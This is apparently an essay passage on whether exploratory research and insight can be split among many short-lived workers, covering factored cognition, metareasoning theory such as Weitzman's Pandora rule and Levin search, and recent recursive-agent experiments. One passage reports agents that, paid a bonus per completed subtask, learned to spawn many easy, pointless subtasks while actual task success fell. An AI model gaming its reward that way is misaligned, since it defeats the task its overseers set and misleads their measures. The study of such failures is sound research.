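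*An Elaboration Account of Insight* (MacLellan, 2011) also explains insight as search. On this account, people get stuck because their heuristics lead them to the wrong part of the search space. They then reformulate the problem, and the solution seems sudden because good heuristics find it quickly in the new space. Defenders of a special process can accept the quick search at the end, but they disagree about the reformulation, which is involuntary in Ohlsson's theory.

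An experiment with a matchstick puzzle suggests that people may need help with both how they search and how they see the problem. The matchsticks form a cross of five squares, and the solver has to move three sticks to leave four squares of equal size. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* tested 168 people and found that a hint about how to search did little by itself, as did a hint about how to see the figure, but the two together raised the solution rate. Dividing the search among many workers would therefore be of limited use if they all described the figure badly, and even with a good description they could still have a lot to search.

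Ormerod and Ross call it a "phenomenological fallacy" to settle the dispute by how insight feels, and want psychologists to study the feeling separately from how people make discoveries. This seems right when asking whether the work can be divided. An answer can arrive suddenly after a search that the person wasn't aware of, and a group might be able to carry out the same search explicitly. The experiments so far suggest this is possible for small puzzles with a few hidden assumptions, but they don't establish it for discoveries that take years.

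Part of the change may depend on what the person is handling, though both accounts also place it inside one person's head. Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues (2016), in *Insight with Hands and Things*, asked people to put 17 animals into four pens so that each pen held an odd number. Four odd numbers add up to an even number, so separate pens can't work. One solution is to put all the animals in one pen and build the other three around it, so that every pen contains 17.

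Some participants could sketch on a tablet, while others had model animals and material for building pens. In both experiments, the builders were much more likely to solve the puzzle. People who think of the puzzle as arithmetic have little reason to consider overlapping pens, but someone moving physical pens may overlap two by accident and notice. A worker given only the written question would have to imagine the overlap.

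## Can exploration be reduced to asking what to try next?

A worker who doesn't know which subquestion to ask can make that the first subquestion. This is the main reply to the objection, and Stuhlmüller described it in his 2018 talk for Ought. He thought that if factored cognition was to compete with other ways of solving problems, workers couldn't rely on spotting a good split themselves and would have to use the tree to find out which splits work well. He called this in some ways the most important of his examples.

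In his pattern, the label #1 stands for the problem. The worker asks, "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and gets an answer, #2. She then asks for the result of applying approach #2 to problem #1. She sends both questions to other workers. If the first question has a larger budget, the approach could change radically. She can also go up another level and ask how to look for an approach.

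In a written example from Ought, a worker has to work out how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. The worker asks for a few different approaches, gets a list of five, and asks other workers to apply each one. One approach might be to divide the bathtub's volume by a dime's, which gives about 440,000 for a 150-litre bathtub and a dime of 0.34 cubic centimetres. Another might be to count the dimes that fit in a cup and scale up. That would give a lower number, because dimes leave gaps between them, and the worker would see from the disagreement that the first approach had ignored something.

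Stuhlmüller later added that his examples, most of which split a particular problem directly, involved "a bit of a sleight of hand". For problems far beyond their own abilities, the workers would in effect have to specify general methods for learning concepts and reasoning with them, which he thought was harder to get right.

### Meta-execution

In Stuhlmüller's pattern, a worker decides for herself when to ask about the approach. In meta-execution, a scheme proposed by Christiano, a separate tree of workers chooses each of her actions. The system asks that tree "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 points to her workspace. If the tree answers "ask for 300 × 5019", the system asks for that product, and a new tree chooses the next action.

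If M(H) is a tree whose workers are people, meta-execution is M(M(H)), a tree whose workers are trees. People still make all the choices at the lowest level, but they are now deciding how a choice should be made. They may not see the original question all at once. Ought describes a worker who sees only "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3" and has to decide which pointer to open.

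This removes one of the limits in the objection. A worker alone has at most 15 minutes to think of a subquestion, while a tree of 1,000 workers could spend 250 hours on the same choice. But a task with 1,000 such choices would then take a million workers.

### What stops the regress

If workers can ask how to choose an approach, they can also ask how to choose a way of choosing, and so on. A budget stops this regress. In Christiano's version of meta-execution, the first agent might start with a billion operations. Looking at a message or sending one uses one operation, and the sender of a question must give it part of their remaining budget. An agent with no operations left must reply at once. If each level passes half its budget to the next, a billion operations last for about 30 levels.

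The regress always ends because, at the last level, somebody has to answer from what they already know, but that answer might be a poor guess.

The exercise of proving that T² + T + I is never nilpotent, for any 7 × 7 matrix T of real numbers, shows how the levels in between could help. The ideal answer to "What approach should we take?" is to look for a vector that T only stretches, and anyone who can say this already has the insight. A worker who can't might still give advice that suits almost any problem, such as starting with the smallest cases:

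- If T is 1 × 1, it is just a number t. Then t² + t + 1 = (t + ½)² + ¾, which is positive, so no power of it is zero.
- If T is 2 × 2, the claim is false. Let T turn every arrow in the plane by 120°. Then T² turns it by 240° and I leaves it alone. Three arrows of equal length pointing in evenly spaced directions add up to zero, so T² + T + I is zero.
- The next question is what a 7 × 7 matrix must have that this rotation lacks. The rotation changes the direction of every arrow. When the number of rows is odd, there is always some arrow whose direction the matrix keeps or reverses, or which it shrinks to zero. This is the standard theorem that the proof needs.

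This list is much easier to write with the proof at hand, and real workers would also try cases that teach them nothing. But a person can suggest a small case, or ask why one case differs from another, without knowing the solution. General advice can sometimes lead to the missing insight, even when the top question can't be answered directly.

If the problem needs a concept that nobody has formed, asking what to try next may stop producing useful advice. Going up a level then puts a vaguer question to workers with the same knowledge. They can keep suggesting approaches, but five suggestions at each of ten levels gives nearly ten million combinations. The search is still worthwhile if a short trial can show which approaches are promising.

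Ought recognised a similar problem with letting workers inspect the whole tree for mistakes. A system that could reason about such a large computation could use this ability to fix its own weaknesses, but it might need to fix those weaknesses before it could reason that well.

Christiano has said it is an open question whether many short-lived agents can hold what one long-lived thinker has learned, and he asked for examples of understanding that could not be divided among them. When a critic had earlier suggested calculus, he answered that people can pass on anything they can formalise, and that intuition only reaches the same conclusions faster. This seems right for calculus as students learn it today, but it is less convincing for its inventors, because they had no formal version to pass on.

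### The comparison with AlphaZero

Christiano gave Dai a different reason to think that amplification could reproduce insight. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying things and getting a score. Christiano argued that if such a system can learn to be creative, amplification can too, because workers can search during the amplification step. The process then has the same structure as AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero.

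He had made the comparison in a 2017 post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. AlphaGo Zero learns to predict who will win and which move its tree search will choose, and both predictions guide the 1,600 steps of search before each move. Better predictions make the next search stronger, which gives the program better moves to learn from. Amplification replaces the move predictions with a question-answering agent, and the tree search with a team of copies of that agent.

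Dai replied that a search inside the amplification step would still be exponentially slow. Christiano answered that AlphaZero's search tree is exponentially large too. AlphaZero explores a small part of the tree, learns a fast but imperfect imitation of the result, and uses what it has learned at the edges of the next search, so that search reaches further.

In the discussion under his post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general, because somebody eventually wins the game. Even random play produces a winner, so the program can learn from every game. Many problems lack this advantage. A proof checker also gives a definite verdict, but almost every attempt at a hard theorem fails, and a long run of failures may contain little information about what to try next.

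### The parity heuristic

Saunders suggested that an agent could start by searching short binary strings exhaustively, learn which parts of the search space are usually empty, and skip those parts when it searches longer strings. Dai doubted that the agent could use what it had learned.

Suppose the agent has to find a string s that passes a test involving another string, t. By practising on strings of length 20, it has learned that s almost always starts with 1 if t contains an odd number of 1s, and with 0 otherwise. Now it has to find a string of length 21, so it asks one copy of itself to search the strings that start with 0 and another to search those that start with 1. Each copy has 20 digits left to fill, which makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 candidates. The heuristic doesn't help either copy, because it concerns only the first digit, which is already fixed. The agent can't use the heuristic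 to choose between the branches either, because it can't see what it has learned.

Saunders proposed that before starting on a branch, the parent should ask a copy of the agent how likely the search there is to find a solution. The copy can use the parity heuristic to answer without being able to explain it. This is a good reply to the part of Dai's objection about heuristics that people can't put into words, since the copy only has to give a number.

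Suppose there is exactly one solution, equally likely to be anywhere in its branch, and the heuristic picks the right branch 95% of the time. If the parent searches the branches in random order, it tests about 1,049,000 candidates on average. With the query, it tests about 577,000, or 45% fewer. In the worst case, it tests all 2,097,152 either way. Even a perfect parity heuristic could only halve the average, because it determines just one of the 21 digits.

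To shorten the search further, the agent needs useful estimates deeper in the tree. If it could judge each digit correctly 95% of the time, it would reach a complete string in only 21 choices, and that string would be the solution about a third of the time.

Dai then asked about a different kind of heuristic, which runs an algorithm G on t to produce a list of guesses for the whole string. If 70 out of 100 guesses start with 1, the query can direct the parent to that branch, but the copy that searches it receives only the first digit, not the list. That copy would have to run G again, on longer strings than it practised on. Saunders thought some agents could learn to do this, though simple methods of the time were bad at it. He also argued that not every heuristic has to carry over, as long as enough do for each round to reach a little further. He accepted that, for agents within some range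 of ability, this could leave problems that an amplified agent couldn't solve but an agent trained without these safety constraints could.

A new representation is even harder to pass on this way. On the chessboard with two missing corners, an accurate estimate would be zero for every placement of the first domino. A worker might suspect that no covering exists, but the estimates wouldn't lead her to consider the colours of the squares.

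Answering the query also requires a judgement that Metcalfe and Wiebe's students made badly on insight puzzles. Other students' success rates were a better guide, and an agent that has learned from many earlier searches has something similar to rely on. On a research problem unlike any of those searches, it would lack that guide, as the students did.

### Agents that choose their own subtasks

Language models can now divide up a task and give the parts to copies of themselves. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let models write programs that split a long text and send the pieces to further model calls. The models usually looked at some of the material before choosing how to split it. They often recovered from a bad split, but the first attempt still affected the final result.

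Further levels of delegation can worsen performance. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of this work, the model DeepSeek v3.2 always found a fact hidden in a long text when it worked alone, but its accuracy fell to 85% with one level of delegation and 70% with two. On a test that requires combining information from a whole text, the same model scored 0 alone, 42.1 with one level and 33.7 with two. Another model, Kimi K2, did best on that test without delegation.

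In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide when to launch copies of themselves and what to ask those copies. In one test, a small model had to craft items whose ingredients sometimes had to be crafted first. After training on items with four to six levels of ingredients, it succeeded 88% of the time on items with seven to nine levels, compared with 20% for a model trained to work alone. But each recipe lists its ingredients, so the model could read the next subquestions from the recipe.

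Questions that require a chain of web searches are closer to exploration. One example is to find the year of a film based on a legend about the last ruler of a Southeast Asian state, without being told the state, the ruler or the legend. Delegation raised the success rate on 50 such questions from 24% to 40%, but on the questions that agents solved both with and without it, delegating took about 18 times as long. Most subtasks needed the answer to an earlier one, and only 1.6% ran at the same time as others, compared with 84% in the crafting test. Gandhi and colleagues also noted that the subtasks in their experiments were mostly smaller versions of the original task, while real work often requires quite different ones.

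Rewarding agents for delegating can backfire. When Gandhi and colleagues gave a parent agent a bonus for each subtask its copies completed, the agents learned to launch many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and their success rate on the actual tasks fell sharply. Basing the bonus on the proportion of subtasks completed avoided this.

Even that bonus depends only on whether the copies solved their subtasks, and they can solve all of them even if the parent set the wrong ones. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, tried to reward the choice of how to split the task. If the whole task succeeds, the parent earns credit for each delegation according to the share of the tree's lowest-level work done under it. This raised success from 5% to 23% on the hardest of a set of text games that require coordination, but success fell from 12% to 6% on the hardest crafting tasks.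 The measure is crude, since a parent that handed the entire task to a single copy would earn full credit without splitting anything. Without training, the option to delegate raised a model's success rate by only three to four percentage points.

### Learning to split from examples

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (Light and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called DOLORES, which comes close to Stuhlmüller's pattern. At each step, a language model writes a short program that can run ordinary code, ask a model a question or give a subtask to a new copy of DOLORES. Light and colleagues compared it with four other systems on four tests, using three models. DOLORES scored highest in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and on average it scored 24.8% higher than the best competitor.

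One question asks for the friend of the daughter-in-law of a person born on a certain date. A competing agent found the person, saw that the article listed no daughter-in-law, and gave up. DOLORES looked up the person's son, then the son's wife, and then her friend. The question doesn't mention a son, so DOLORES had to come up with the subquestion of who the son was.

The regress caused no trouble in practice. DOLORES went about three levels deep on average. Only 12 of 14,148 runs went deeper than ten levels, and all 12 finished. DOLORES used about 13 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the other systems. When Light and colleagues gave the strongest competitor on each test similar computation, by running it several times and taking a majority vote, DOLORES still scored higher, though on one test only by 0.346 to 0.337.

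However, people had given DOLORES between five and ten examples of good decompositions for each test. Light and colleagues removed the examples, and then tried replacing them with written principles for splitting tasks. These are the scores with the model Qwen3-32B, where 1 is perfect:

| Test | Best competitor | DOLORES | No examples | Principles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds (linking facts across documents) | 0.281 | 0.346 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
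| PhantomWiki (family and friendship puzzles) | 0.252 | 0.369 | 0.113 | 0.080 |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Oolong-real (long transcripts) | 0.077 | 0.132 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

Without examples, scores fell by about 70% on average, and the principles made them slightly worse. Some of the fall may have been unrelated to decomposition, because the examples also showed the model how to write DOLORES programs. But Light and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples, and that DOLORES can't handle a new field that needs very different decompositions unless someone supplies new examples. This is a serious problem for the reply to the objection, since research often needs a decomposition that nobody has used before. The models were much weaker, though, than the best ones of late 2026, which may need fewer examples.

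An agent can also collect its own examples. *LAGO* (2026) describes a system that keeps a library of methods for subtasks and reuses them. In one run, it used a method from the library for 84% of its subtasks. It still had to recognise which method suited each subtask, a step many people missed in the tumour experiment. It solved four fewer of 50 tasks when it couldn't break them into subtasks.

Current models do very well when someone else chooses the approach. In *DecompGym* (2026), by Cheng, Ye and colleagues, twelve models wrote programs for 81 planning problems, such as deciding which warehouses to open and which customers each should serve. The instructions named one of two standard types of decomposition, and the models had to work out the details. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 81 problems on the first attempt, and seven of the twelve models solved more than 90%. Both types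 have decades of published research behind them. For methods this familiar, the best models can already answer Stuhlmüller's second question, about the result of applying an approach, once somebody has answered the first.

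## How should a limited reasoner divide its search effort?

A worker who asks for approaches and gets five still has to decide which to try first and when to give up on it. In a tree of workers, somebody also has to decide which open question gets attention next. In Ought's early experiments, this job proved too difficult for a human manager, so a program took it over. In the long run, Ought wanted the workers in the tree to make these decisions themselves, by answering questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?"

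Metareasoning means deciding which computation to do next and when to stop. If a simple rule did this well, workers wouldn't have to know which approach was right, because the rule would turn their rough estimates into an order of search. Choosing well can save a great deal of work. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) mention in *Learning to select computations* that the chess computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second to narrowly beat Garry Kasparov, who examined about three.

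### The value of a computation

In work published from 1988 to 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a way to choose computations by their value. The value of a computation is the expected value of the best action after it, minus the value of the best action now, minus the loss from the time and other resources it uses. A computation that can't change the reasoner's choice therefore has negative value.

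Suppose a researcher has a safe method worth 50. A riskier method is worth 100 if two independent facts both hold, and nothing otherwise. Each fact has a probability of 0.4, and checking either one reduces the researcher's payoff by 1.

- Without any checks, the risky method is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16, so she would choose the safe one.
- If she checks one fact and it holds, the risky method is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40, and she would still choose the safe one. The check can't change her choice, so its value is 50 − 50 − 1 = −1.
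- She could also plan to check one fact, and then the other if the first holds. There is a 0.16 chance that both hold and she gains 50, which is worth 8 on average. The checks cost 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 on average, so the plan is worth 6.6.

A reasoner who looks only one step ahead would stop before the first check and miss a plan worth 6.6. Russell and Wefald's full definition avoids this by assuming that the reasoner continues in the best way after each computation. But finding that best way can take far more work than the computation itself.

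The one-step rule may choose the wrong computation or stop too early, but it never continues too long. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that whenever the rule calls for another computation, the best policy also continues.

Stopping too early is a serious fault in exploratory work. In the exercise about 7 × 7 matrices, the useful question came from comparing the 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 cases, and neither case would have suggested it alone. Someone who judged each subquestion only by what its own answer would change might ask about neither. She would do better to set aside effort for both, but she would first have to suspect that they belong together.

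The rule can still be useful. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied it to the board game Othello, although they had shown that its assumption was "untenable in general". Their program soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions the same way, while examining far fewer of them. According to Callaway and colleagues, looking one step ahead is enough when each further computation helps less than the one before.

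Callaway and colleagues also trained a program to estimate the full value of a computation. Before costs, a computation's benefit is at least what the reasoner would gain by stopping right after it, and at most what perfect information would be worth. In the example with two facts, these limits are 0 and 8. The program learned from practice how much weight to give each limit. In one test, it could make up to 29 noisy observations before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. It scored within 5.2% of the best possible policy at every cost of observation and averaged 20.3% better than the one-step rule, but it had practised on many problems of exactly this kind.

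A fixed limit on effort can also end a search too early. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy never uses more effort, on average, than perfect information would be worth, but a particular search can take much more. Suppose a researcher knows that one option succeeds half the time and that another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. She tests the second option with trials that take little effort, and the results alternate between success and failure. After each pair of trials, she knows exactly as much about which option is better as she did at the start. If a trial was worth the effort then, it still is, however many she has already run. A supervisor who closes every workspace after 15 minutes will therefore sometimes end a search that is still worth continuing.

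### Which approach to try first

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives an exact rule for choosing among uncertain approaches. In its model, Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. She pays to open a box, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found. Opening a box is like finding out whether an approach works.

Suppose a box costs c to open and contains a prize v with probability p, and nothing otherwise. Imagine that Pandora already holds a prize z. If she opens the box, she pays c and ends up with v with probability p, or with z if the box is empty. Opening it makes no difference to her on average when

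z = pv + (1 − p)z − c, which gives z = v − c/p.

This value of z is the box's index. Weitzman proved that Pandora should always open the box with the highest index next, and stop once she holds a prize worth more than the index of every closed box.

Here are two approaches to the same problem:

| | Prize | Probability | Cost | Expected net value | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
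| Safer approach | 60 | 0.8 | 5 | 43 | 53.75 |

The researcher should try the long shot first, although its expected net value is about a third of the safer approach's. If it succeeds, she can stop without trying the safer approach. If she begins with the safer approach and wins 60, she should still try the long shot, because 60 is below its index of 75, so she would end up trying both whatever happened. Starting with the long shot therefore saves the safer approach's cost of 5 with probability 0.2, which raises the average net payoff from 48.4 to 49.4. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for Weitzman's own example, in which a company should first research the technology with the lower expected value.

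When every approach would achieve the same goal, as when any proof of a theorem would do, the simpler rule is to start with the approach that has the highest probability of success per unit of effort. An idea that has a 10% chance of working and takes an hour to test should come before one that has a 50% chance and takes ten hours. The search then takes ten hours on average, compared with ten and a half in the other order.

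Weitzman's rule is well suited to a tree of workers because each box's index depends only on that box. A worker could ask a different person to estimate each approach's prize, its probability and the effort required, then compare the resulting indices. None of these people would need to know about the other approaches.

This works only if the approaches are independent and Pandora can open as many boxes as she likes. If a worker has time for just one attempt, she should choose the safer approach, because 43 is more than 15. Weitzman expected it to help to start with a box that reveals something about the others, but he saw no simple general rule for this. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, later showed that an index rule is still optimal for a large class of learning processes during the search.

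Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that the order can also change if someone may adopt an approach without testing it. An example from Hay and colleagues shows that it may then be impossible to rank options by an index calculated separately for each. Option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in both cases. Checking an option reveals its true value but subtracts 0.2 from the result. With only these two options, checking A first is better, with an expected result of 1.05 compared with about 1.01. If there is also an option C worth exactly 1, checking B first is better, with 1.20 compared with about 1.14. A and B are the same in both cases, so workers who scored each one separately could not get the right order both times, and somebody has to consider all the options together.

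### Searching without knowing the odds

Weitzman's rule requires estimates of how likely each line of search is to succeed and how much effort it will take, and at the start of a research problem these may be little better than guesses. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that needs no such estimates, as long as a computer can check a proposed solution. It runs all possible programs at once and gives a program of ℓ bits a share of the time proportional to 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the share. If a program of length ℓ finds a solution in time t, the whole search takes at most about 2^ℓ × t.

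If the program that solves a problem is 20 bits long and runs for one second, Levin's search takes about a million seconds, or 12 days. If the program is 40 bits long, the length of five typed characters, the search takes about 35,000 years. The factor 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, stays the same as the problems get larger, so in theory Levin's search is within a constant factor of the fastest program for any kind of problem whose solutions are easy to check. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm* reduces the factor to 5 for very large problems and extends the method to well-defined problems whose solutions can't easily be checked, but his method starts with an enormous fixed amount of computation.

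Levin's search is easy to divide because each worker can run a different program independently. Unlike a plain search through every text, it also limits the time spent on each candidate. However, it would take too long to find a program of realistic length unless something made the useful programs shorter. Naming a useful concept does this, because a program can then refer to the concept in a few bits instead of spelling it out. In experiments with the *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, a program that reuses its earlier solutions, this made Levin's kind of search 1,000 times faster, which is about the speedup from removing ten bits from the program it had to find.

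Restarting is another policy for someone who knows very little. Some methods always give a correct answer when they finish, but take a random amount of time because they make random choices. In an example from *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), such a method has a 1% chance of finishing within a second and otherwise runs forever. It will probably never finish if started only once, but restarting it every second reduces the average wait to about 100 seconds.

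The second person has to know that one second is the right limit. In 1993 Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman found a sequence of time limits that works without this knowledge. It begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, repeats those seven limits, then adds an 8, and continues in the same way. After every two runs of one length, the search does one run twice as long, so it spends equal time on short and long runs. Scaman (2023), in *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen’s Inequalities*, explains that this sequence is slower than the best possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the running time.

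Starting a new worker with no memory is a kind of restart. This suits a problem where success depends on a lucky first idea, because each new worker has another chance to think of it. It doesn't suit a problem where progress builds up slowly and is hard to pass on in notes. If one unit in the sequence is 15 minutes, the seventh run lasts an hour and the fifteenth lasts two hours, and the longest runs keep growing without limit. Factored cognition stops every run at 15 minutes. A tree could match the sequence by letting a few workers stay much longer, but their reasoning would be the hardest for a supervisor to follow.

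### When choosing the first question is hard

With good estimates, a reasoner might still be unable to calculate the best plan. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), described a robot that comes to a gap in the floor. The gap is a staircase, a hole or a canyon, each with probability one third. Going down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it should walk away, for a value of 0, unless it is certain. It can ask three questions:

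- Am I inside a building? "Yes" means a staircase, while "no" leaves all three possibilities.
- If I drop something into the gap, do I hear it land? "Yes" rules out a canyon, and "no" rules out a staircase.
- Can I walk around the gap? "Yes" rules out a canyon, while "no" leaves all three possibilities.

When two answers would both fit the truth, the robot is equally likely to get either. If it has time for one question, it should ask whether it is inside, because only this question can identify the gap in one step. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something, even though this can't identify the gap alone. If it hears a landing, it should then ask whether it is inside. Otherwise, it should ask whether it can walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12, compared with at most 1/3 for a plan that starts with any other question, including the one that is best when there is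 time for only one.

Anyone can work out the best plan for three questions. With more questions and possibilities, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing the best plan is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists expect such problems to be harder than finding solutions that are easy to check. Deciding which of several actions to investigate next is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem of finding an easily checked solution, even when investigating each action takes a single step.

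Dividing time among several problems can also be hard when the reasoner knows exactly how much progress each hour will bring. In another of their examples, a newspaper company has delivery routes to improve in three cities. With five hours of computing time, it could spend three on the first city and two on the second, and save 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city and save 4. The plan changes because work on the third city brings a large gain only after several hours. If each hour always brought a smaller gain than the one before, a computer could find the best division quickly. Research is more like the third city, because it often requires long preparation before it produces any results.

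These results support the objection less than they seem to. They concern the best possible plan in the worst case, and a good plan may be much easier to find. Conitzer and Sandholm said they didn't intend the results as an argument against metareasoning. One person working for years faces the same problems, so the results don't show that a tree of workers would do worse. But they do rule out a fast, general method for always choosing the best next question. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, had already pointed out that deciding how to limit one's reasoning may be no simpler than the original decision, which is why a regress of meta-level questions has to end in a guess.

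### Approaches nobody has thought of

All these methods except Levin's search and restarts begin with a list of options. The robot has three questions and Pandora has a fixed set of boxes. A person trying to cover the chessboard with two missing corners might list places for the first domino but not think to list the colours of the squares, and then even a perfect ranking of the list wouldn't help.

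Economists have extended Weitzman's rule to let the searcher look for new boxes, and in some cases this option has its own index. Suppose the researcher with the long shot and the safer approach could also spend an hour trying to think of something better. The hour costs 5, and if it succeeds, it gives her an approach certain to win 100. With a 10% chance of success, the hour has an index of 100 − 5/0.1 = 50, so she should try both existing approaches first. With a 25% chance, its index is 80, so she should think before trying either. She could estimate the chance on a familiar kind of problem from how often such an hour had helped before, but on a new research problem she would have no good way to tell 10% from 25%.

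Levin's search runs every program, so it includes approaches that nobody has thought of. But it tries them in order of length and running time, which is why it takes so long.

### How people keep planning manageable

Some psychologists explain human planning as the best use of limited mental effort, an approach called resource-rational analysis. Splitting a task can save a lot of that effort. For example, if a route takes ten steps with three choices at each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible routes. A traveller who knows which landmark lies halfway can plan the two halves separately and consider only 243 + 243 = 486 half-routes. But if there are 100 possible landmarks and no clue which one is right, trying them all could mean considering 48,600 half-routes, and most of the saving disappears.

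*Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called Lightbot to show how people divide a task in their heads, which researchers can't normally see. Players write a program that guides a robot around a grid to switch on lights. They can put a series of instructions into a subroutine and call it whenever they need it. In one puzzle, a solution takes 18 instructions when written out in full, but only 13 with a subroutine for walking three squares and switching on a light.

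People preferred programs that were short and took few steps, as a resource-rational account would predict. They also reused subroutines more often than either preference could explain. For example, more people wrote a program that used one subroutine three times than one that used a subroutine twice, although the first was no shorter and took no fewer steps. Correa and colleagues predicted the choices better with a model in which each use of a subroutine makes the next use more likely.

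This habit makes sense if thinking of a new subroutine takes more effort than reusing an old one, but it could also keep people using a familiar split when the problem needs a different one. Lightbot players can see the whole grid, including any repeating pattern, so the game tests how people choose among splits that are already visible. It provides less evidence about how people find a split when they have to explore before they can see the pattern.

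People also need to know when to stop searching. When someone can't remember a name, a feeling of knowing it is a reason to keep trying. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes work by Callaway and others that explains this feeling as a signal for when to keep searching memory. Metcalfe and Wiebe's students had no comparable signal for insight puzzles.

### Language models that budget their own thinking

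Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and each extra word takes computing time. As Oh and Gobet explain, De Sabbata and colleagues trained models in 2024 with a reward based on the value of computation. The reward was how much the reasoning raised the log probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for its length. The models learned to reason briefly on easy problems and longer on hard ones. They wrote roughly 20 to 37% less while answering about as well.

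In 2025, other researchers trained agents to decide when to make a plan in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and build tools. Agents that planned only some of the time did better than those that planned before every move and those that never planned. Constant planning took a lot of computation and could make the agents play worse. Similarly, in the 2026 experiments on models that pass work to copies of themselves, a second level of delegation sometimes lowered accuracy.

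Learning how much to think seems easier than learning to recover from a bad first choice. In a 2025 experiment by Luo and colleagues, cited by Oh and Gobet, accuracy fell by nearly 20% when models began with a poor approach, and checking their work afterwards rarely helped. The theory of restarts suggests that giving the problem to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the poor beginning is an easy remedy. Oh and Gobet propose that models judge a problem's difficulty and choose a strategy before they start, but they did not test this.

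De Sabbata and colleagues could calculate their reward because they had the correct answer to every training question. Nobody has the answer to an open research problem, so a model working on one would have to rely on what it learned from solved problems.

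## What happened when people shared an exploratory search?

People can share a search in three ways. They can make independent attempts, where everyone starts afresh and one success is enough for the group. They can add to a shared record, so that each person begins with what others have found. Or they can divide the problem, so that each person solves a part without having to understand the rest. Factored cognition requires dividing the problem, but a group can succeed in the other two ways even when nobody has found a good way to divide it.

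Independent tries work like restarts in a computer search, so they help only if someone could succeed alone in the time available. If each of 41 workers has a 5% chance of solving a puzzle in ten minutes, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought tested its relay of workers on puzzles from Project Euler, a website that sets problems requiring both mathematics and programming and checks the answers. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are 190,569,291, so the solver needs a clever way to count them. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, each player had ten minutes before someone new to the problem took over the code and shared notes.

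The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. They worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the problems. Even at 90 minutes a problem, one person could have solved 32 in that time, but this comparison is unfair to the relay because the players spread their turns over many problems. The average problem got only about seven turns, and many chains stopped early. Ought did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone. It concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient, and thought that practice might help.

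The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits differ by 1. Their program recorded which digits it had used, but an error in one line left out the first digit. The bug was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a long program, which was hardly possible in ten minutes.

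One player recalled receiving ten pages of notes with no clear next step. A few times, this player spent the whole turn reading the problem and what others had tried. Other players began crossing out dead ends and labelling their notes so later players would know what to skip, and players spent some turns entirely on tidying up.

The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained step. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer can write such a test in ten minutes without knowing what it is for, so this step really could be separated from the rest of the problem. But somebody first had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed the test.

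### Wentworth and Shah

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued, in what he called a deliberately one-sided rant, that anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted the relay's result, because people can't factor problems in general. He gave the example of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law. If they could easily divide the problem between them, they should write as good a contract as an owner who is also an expert in law. Wentworth expected them to do worse, as he had seen happen with product designers and programmers. He knew of no general solution, though businesses would gain a lot from one.

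He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But a tree of workers has to divide every difficult subproblem, and one that nobody can divide may ruin the whole answer.

An engineer who replied to Wentworth had often worked in teams of ten that designed something better than any member could have designed alone. They did this by constantly explaining things to each other, until their understanding of the whole design largely overlapped. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappeared when someone realised that the customer needed something slightly different. The engineer thought such a project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100, each spending a tenth of the time.

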